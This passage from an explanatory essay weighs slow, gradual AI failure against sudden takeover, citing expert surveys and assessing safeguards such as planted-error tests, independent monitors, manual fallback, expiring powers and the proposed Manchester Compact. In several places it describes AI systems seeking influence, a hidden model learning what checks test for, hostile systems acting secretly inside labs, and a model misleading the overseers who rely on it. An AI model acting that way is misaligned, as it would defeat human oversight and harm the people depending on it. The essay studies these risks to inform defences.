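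If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about speed, the slow scenarios become less worrying, and Christiano accepts this about his own. But some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Hundreds of hospitals were using the sepsis tool before outside researchers showed how badly it worked, so safety concerns hadn't kept it out. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and companies have given AI much more work since.

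Slow adoption also gives people more time to become dependent. Electricity did little for factories for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around it. After that, a factory could hardly go back to steam. If ministries and banks reorganise themselves around AI in the same way, a slow start won't make the change easier to undo. A slow start helps only if the serious problems appear before the reorganisation, while somebody still remembers how to do the work without AI.

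### Could governments ban the dangerous uses?

A government that recognises a dangerous use of AI could ban that use without stopping AI research. Regulators usually work this way, letting companies sell a product and restricting it when something goes wrong. Governments may also act in advance. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If the companies in Critch's Production Web began to use up the world's oxygen, people would presumably protest, sue and demand a law. AI systems with different employers might also keep one another in check, since a newspaper's AI would gain readers by exposing a company's AI.

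This is a strong argument against any scenario that depends on one obviously dangerous use. In the slow scenarios, though, it is hard to decide what to ban. An AI system that checks loan applications, drafts a tax rule or schedules repairs is harmless enough on its own. The danger comes from depending on thousands of such systems at once. And a newspaper's AI protects people only while they can still understand its reports and make the government act on them.

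Bans on developing more powerful AI face similar problems. Cappelen and colleagues list several obstacles, all of which a ban would have to overcome: people don't agree that the danger exists, AI is profitable, societies come to depend on it, and each developer expects its rivals to continue. One route to a ban is an accident that frightens everyone. They doubt that just any accident would be enough, because a small one may not persuade people and a very large one is less likely to happen. People must also see that AI caused the accident and that engineers couldn't have prevented it with a simple repair.

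The last two conditions are hard to meet in a slow failure. Experts can blame job losses on interest rates. Engineers can repair each fault, as they do for years in Christiano's and Karnofsky's stories, and the repair removes the reason for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million. Both dangers are well known, yet no government has banned cars or everything that pollutes the air.

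Even a government that wants a ban has to consider rivals abroad, as the strict countries in the Production Web do. Banning AI therapy would do little harm to a country's exports or army, but banning AI from factories or military planning would do far more, and officials might reasonably wait for an international agreement. The ozone treaty shows that governments can reach one, but in that case they had a cheap substitute for CFCs.

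### How likely do experts think slow failure is?

Most surveys about AI catastrophe don't separate slow failure from sudden takeover. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is an early exception. It went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They were asked to assume that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it.

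| Scenario | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly takes over the world | 10–12.5% |
| Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically (the second part of Christiano's 2019 post) | 10–12.5% |
| AI systems pursue easily measured goals (the first part) | 10–12.5% |
| A war that AI helped to cause | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10–12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

Although the medians were similar, the researchers disagreed a lot. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave an estimate of 70% or more, while 64% of the researchers put at least three scenarios at 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

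The category closest to slow failure was also oddly narrow, because it excluded cases in which AI systems took over in one of the first two ways. Christiano had agreed that his scenario of bad measurement would end in a takeover, so a researcher who found it convincing might have counted it under another category. Critch's Production Web and Kulveit's scenario came later, so anyone who expected something similar would probably have chosen "something else". In reply to a comment about the survey's definition of catastrophe, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

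A newer survey distinguishes many more risks but uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds, so that the experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the experts estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. The estimate was 16.6% for competition between developers or states and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, the highest of the 24.

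The experts also considered a future in which people take practical steps to reduce the risks. Five risks stayed above 10%, including unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power. Competition was no longer among them, which suggests that the experts thought people could reduce racing, and this makes the Production Web slightly less worrying.

But a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that without causing humanity to lose control of civilisation. The risks also overlap, since a race between developers could produce the dangerous capabilities, so the estimates can't be combined as if they were independent. If they were, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would together have about an 85% chance of causing at least one. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as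 a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The answers also depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. The median among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 was 5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and AI had improved a lot between the two surveys.

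Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from almost zero to 99.9%, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Christiano is listed at 46%, but in the 2023 post that gave this figure, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. The rest covered other ways people might irreversibly ruin their future soon after building powerful AI, such as through war or a permanent dystopia. Comparing his 46% with someone else's estimate of a takeover would therefore misrepresent how much they disagree.

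Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody can improve that way at predicting the permanent loss of human control. Researchers could learn more by asking for forecasts about society's attempts to correct itself, such as whether a state's ban on an AI product will still be in force after two years, or whether a ministry that automates an office will be able to reopen it with human staff.

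## Which safeguards suit slow failure, and which suit sudden accidents

Being able to reopen an office with human staff protects a ministry fairly well against slow failure, but it would do little to stop Sable, which needs only one careless company. Safeguards also differ in which of the four steps they strengthen (detection, judgement, decision or enforcement), and a few that help against one kind of failure make the other worse.

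### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their first suggestion is detection. Governments could track the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, how much popular culture they produce, and how complicated laws have become.

Most of these measures are easy to satisfy even if people have no real influence. If a government counts decisions that a person approved, companies will have a person approve them. A better test is to plant mistakes and see who notices. In 2015 undercover investigators tried to carry fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners, and 67 of 70 attempts succeeded. The screeners' ordinary records couldn't have shown what they missed, because they listed only what screeners had found. A ministry could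 slip wrong recommendations into its officials' files and count how many they reject.

These measures suit slow failure because they track trends over years. They would probably miss a sudden, secret mistake, since a hostile system inside one laboratory could act without first changing any national statistic.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose limits on AI, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these limits to strengthen decisions and enforcement but to be mostly stopgaps. A tax, for example, becomes harder to enforce as AI improves. Suppose a clerk costs a bank $100 a day and an AI system that does the same work costs $60. A tax of $40 a day removes the bank's reason to automate. Once the AI costs only $10, the tax has to be $90, and the bank can save that $90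 by moving the work to a country without the tax.

### Checks that fail in different ways

A company whose monitors report few incidents needs to know how many they miss. If two monitors are independent, it can estimate this from the overlap between their reports, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches.

Suppose the first monitor finds 100 incidents and the second finds 80, with 20 on both lists. The second monitor caught 20% of the incidents the first one found, so it probably catches about 20% of all incidents. If its 80 incidents are about 20% of the total, there were about 400. Together the monitors found 160, so they missed about 240.

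Now suppose the monitors share training data and tend to notice the same things, so 60 incidents are on both lists. The same calculation gives a total of only 133. Together the monitors have found 120, so the company concludes that they missed about 13. If the true total is still 400, they missed 280.

Independent checks strengthen detection and judgement, which helps against both slow and sudden failures. The evidence includes the cod surveys for slow failure and the Boeing 737 MAX for sudden accidents. The 737 MAX's flight-control software could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor, although the plane carried two. Faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing then changed the software to compare both sensors. A hidden AI system is harder to check than a broken sensor because it may learn what each check tests for.

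### People who can still do the work

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual switches and the staff knew how to use them.

This safeguard strengthens enforcement, since an order to switch off an AI system has little effect if nobody can run the service without it. Ministers also have less to fear from giving the order, so the decision is easier. The safeguard helps against a sudden accident for the same reason. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed going further by keeping autonomous AI agents out of some critical infrastructure and leaving people in control of functions such as the power supply.

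Staff who stay on the payroll can still lose the skills they need to work without AI. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls, even those who seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Officials who watch an AI system all day may similarly remember which forms to fill in but forget how to tell whether a claim is valid. To keep that skill, they would need to decide real cases without the system. A benefits office that did so for one week a year would give up about 2% of the time AI saves it.

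In November 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that the AI minister then advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". That is sensible advice for a household, but it helps only if the two banks don't depend on the same systems.

### Powers that expire

A legislature could let an agency delegate a task to AI for, say, three years, after which the permission would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. This strengthens the decision step because supporters of the delegation would have to win a vote to keep it, rather than opponents having to win one to end it.

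Legislatures often renew such powers without much thought. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an expiry date, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. But one of the other two came up for renewal in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect millions of Americans' phone records, and Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date probably works best when new information has emerged since the last vote.

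Aviation has a closer parallel to delegating work to AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do some safety certification on its behalf, under a permission that expires. In 2022 the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the five Boeing wanted. The FAA had made a bigger change in 2019, when it took back the job of certifying each new 737 MAX as fit to fly. It could do this before the permission expired because it still employed inspectors who knew how to do the work. An agency with no such staff would have to renew its AI systems' powers regardless of the evidence.

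Expiry dates should apply to permissions to use AI but not to the power to inspect it, because a lapse in oversight would make a sudden accident more likely. Oversight of chemical plants lapsed this way in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew America's programme for protecting them from terrorists and the government lost its authority to inspect more than 3,000 high-risk sites.

### Reporting incidents

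On 1 December 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody warned pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that punishes them. NASA removes their names, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so much else has changed that nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

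Hospitals have had less success with voluntary reporting. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared ways of detecting harm to patients at three American hospitals. Trained reviewers who read patient records found 354 cases in which treatment had harmed a patient, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows that something went wrong, but hospital staff may put an infection after surgery down to bad luck. Slow harm from AI is usually more like the infection, because a clerk who accepts a slightly wrong recommendation has no incident to report.

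Reporting helps institutions detect problems, and it suits sudden accidents best because they are more likely to begin with an employee noticing something strange. But reporting doesn't guarantee a good decision. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

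### Agreements to slow the race

When an agreement binds every competitor, each loses less by being careful, so such agreements mainly strengthen the decision step. The ozone treaty shows that they can work when members can measure compliance and restrict trade with outsiders. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

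A pause would be difficult to verify. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points out that safety research can be hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and that a developer might disguise training as ordinary use. A badly designed pause could also intensify the race. If companies had to stop building new models but could keep selling old ones, they might rush to win customers before the pause ended.

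Agreements also help against sudden mistakes, because a developer with less to lose from a delay is more likely to stop at the first warning. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing treaty texts and agreed "red lines" in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly after an AI crisis. That is a good plan for a sudden accident that people survive, but a slow failure may never produce a moment when everyone agrees there is a crisis.

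### AI for courts, legislatures and the press

Barak would rather give overseers strong AI than rely on AI systems to refuse bad orders. He doesn't want an AI Snowden that leaks secrets on its own judgement, because that decision belongs to people. An AI monitor could read all of an agency's files, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing among large numbers of documents. It could also read secret material that no human inspector may see, because its operators can erase its memory afterwards.

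A legislature with excellent AI still needs the legal power to demand records, and somebody has to act on what it finds. Search software helped journalists work through the 11.5 million documents of the Panama Papers, which in 2016 exposed how wealthy people hid money offshore, but the journalists had the files only because somebody had leaked them.

The AI tools that overseers use also make mistakes. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. The error came to light because the court's records didn't depend on ChatGPT. If judges, reporters and ministries all relied on one company's model for research, they could share its errors without knowing it, and a hostile model would be advising the people most likely to expose it. AI tools can help overseers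 detect and judge both slow failures and sudden accidents, as long as the overseers don't all buy the same system.

### Control or distribution

Many safeguards either restrict access to powerful AI or spread it more widely, and Barak thinks the two aims often conflict. If only a few approved organisations can use the best models, terrorists will find it harder to get help with a weapon. But those organisations gain an advantage over everyone else, and fewer outsiders can find the models' flaws. Barak fears concentrated power more than most AI safety writers do, and prefers narrow restrictions aimed at measurable dangers. His preference also suits his employer, OpenAI, which sells access to its models.

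Suppose a government orders developers to restrict their strongest models to internal research and national security. This probably works against misuse for a while, because criminals can't ask a model for help if it isn't sold to the public.

An order to keep models internal does much less against a sudden secret mistake. Sable and Agent-4 both go wrong inside the companies that built them, so the order wouldn't have prevented either failure from starting. It might also hide the early signs. Suppose a model does something alarming once in every million sessions. If a company's staff run 10,000 sessions a day, they would see it about once every 100 days on average. If the public runs 100 million sessions a day, it would happen about 100 times a day, and somebody would probably complain on the first day. The public would suffer those 100 failures a day, but the single internal failure might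 occur while the model is helping to train its successor.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that when AI development happens largely out of sight, governments may not recognise new threats in time to respond. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

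Under slow failure, withholding the strongest AI models from sale gives people more time before those models become indispensable, because banks and ministries can't come to depend on a model they can't buy. However, developers and security services would then have far better AI than the courts, legislators and journalists who are supposed to check them, as happens in Barak's "hot mess" scenario.

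Barak argues that internal and military uses are the riskiest, so a model reliable enough for them should be safe enough to release with good monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would readily try a model that might refuse to help, but would hesitate to use one that might expose the plot. This argument is weaker for models that people can download, because nobody can monitor or recall the copies. For other models, internal-only use seems reasonable as a temporary response to a specific danger, if independent evaluators can test the model, the developer has to report internal incidents, and the restriction expires. California already requires large developers to summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Britain has no equivalent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade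 Committee, lists controls on internal use, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous work among the gaps in the country's rules.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four elements. All four are aimed at powerful models and their developers, but some could also help against slow failure if governments measured the right things.

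| Element | Failure it mainly addresses | What governments would need to measure to catch slow failure |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Sudden accidents, and slow failure if "step in" applies to whole services | How well an essential service runs with its AI switched off |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Sudden accidents | Small incidents grouped by cause, with an estimate of how many go unreported |
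| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Sudden accidents | How many planted errors the banks and ministries that use AI catch |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors | Misuse | Whether people can still change a decision, however confident they feel |

The first element could help most against slow failure, but it is also the hardest to deliver. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute had just told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. People can build the ability to step in without waiting for that proof, because it depends on staff, manual equipment and practice as well as on the model.

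The fourth element could do harm if governments took it literally. Public confidence is a proxy for safety, and a government can raise confidence either by making AI safer or by making its problems less visible.

The third element depends on access to companies' models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company with something to hide could stop cooperating. None of the four elements limits competition directly, although a standard that every G20 country enforced would work like the fine that applies to both firms in the payoff example.

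In early December 2026, the Compact was still a proposal. The AI Security Institute was due to publish details of new standards before the G20 summit in Miami that month. Business Quarter reports that Britain hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards sooner.

American support looks doubtful. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that the White House said in September that it would press G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI. The G20 can't compel anyone, though Stan notes that national regulators often cite the language it agrees on. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China.

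Britain needs nobody's agreement, though, to test how well its own benefits offices run with the AI switched off.
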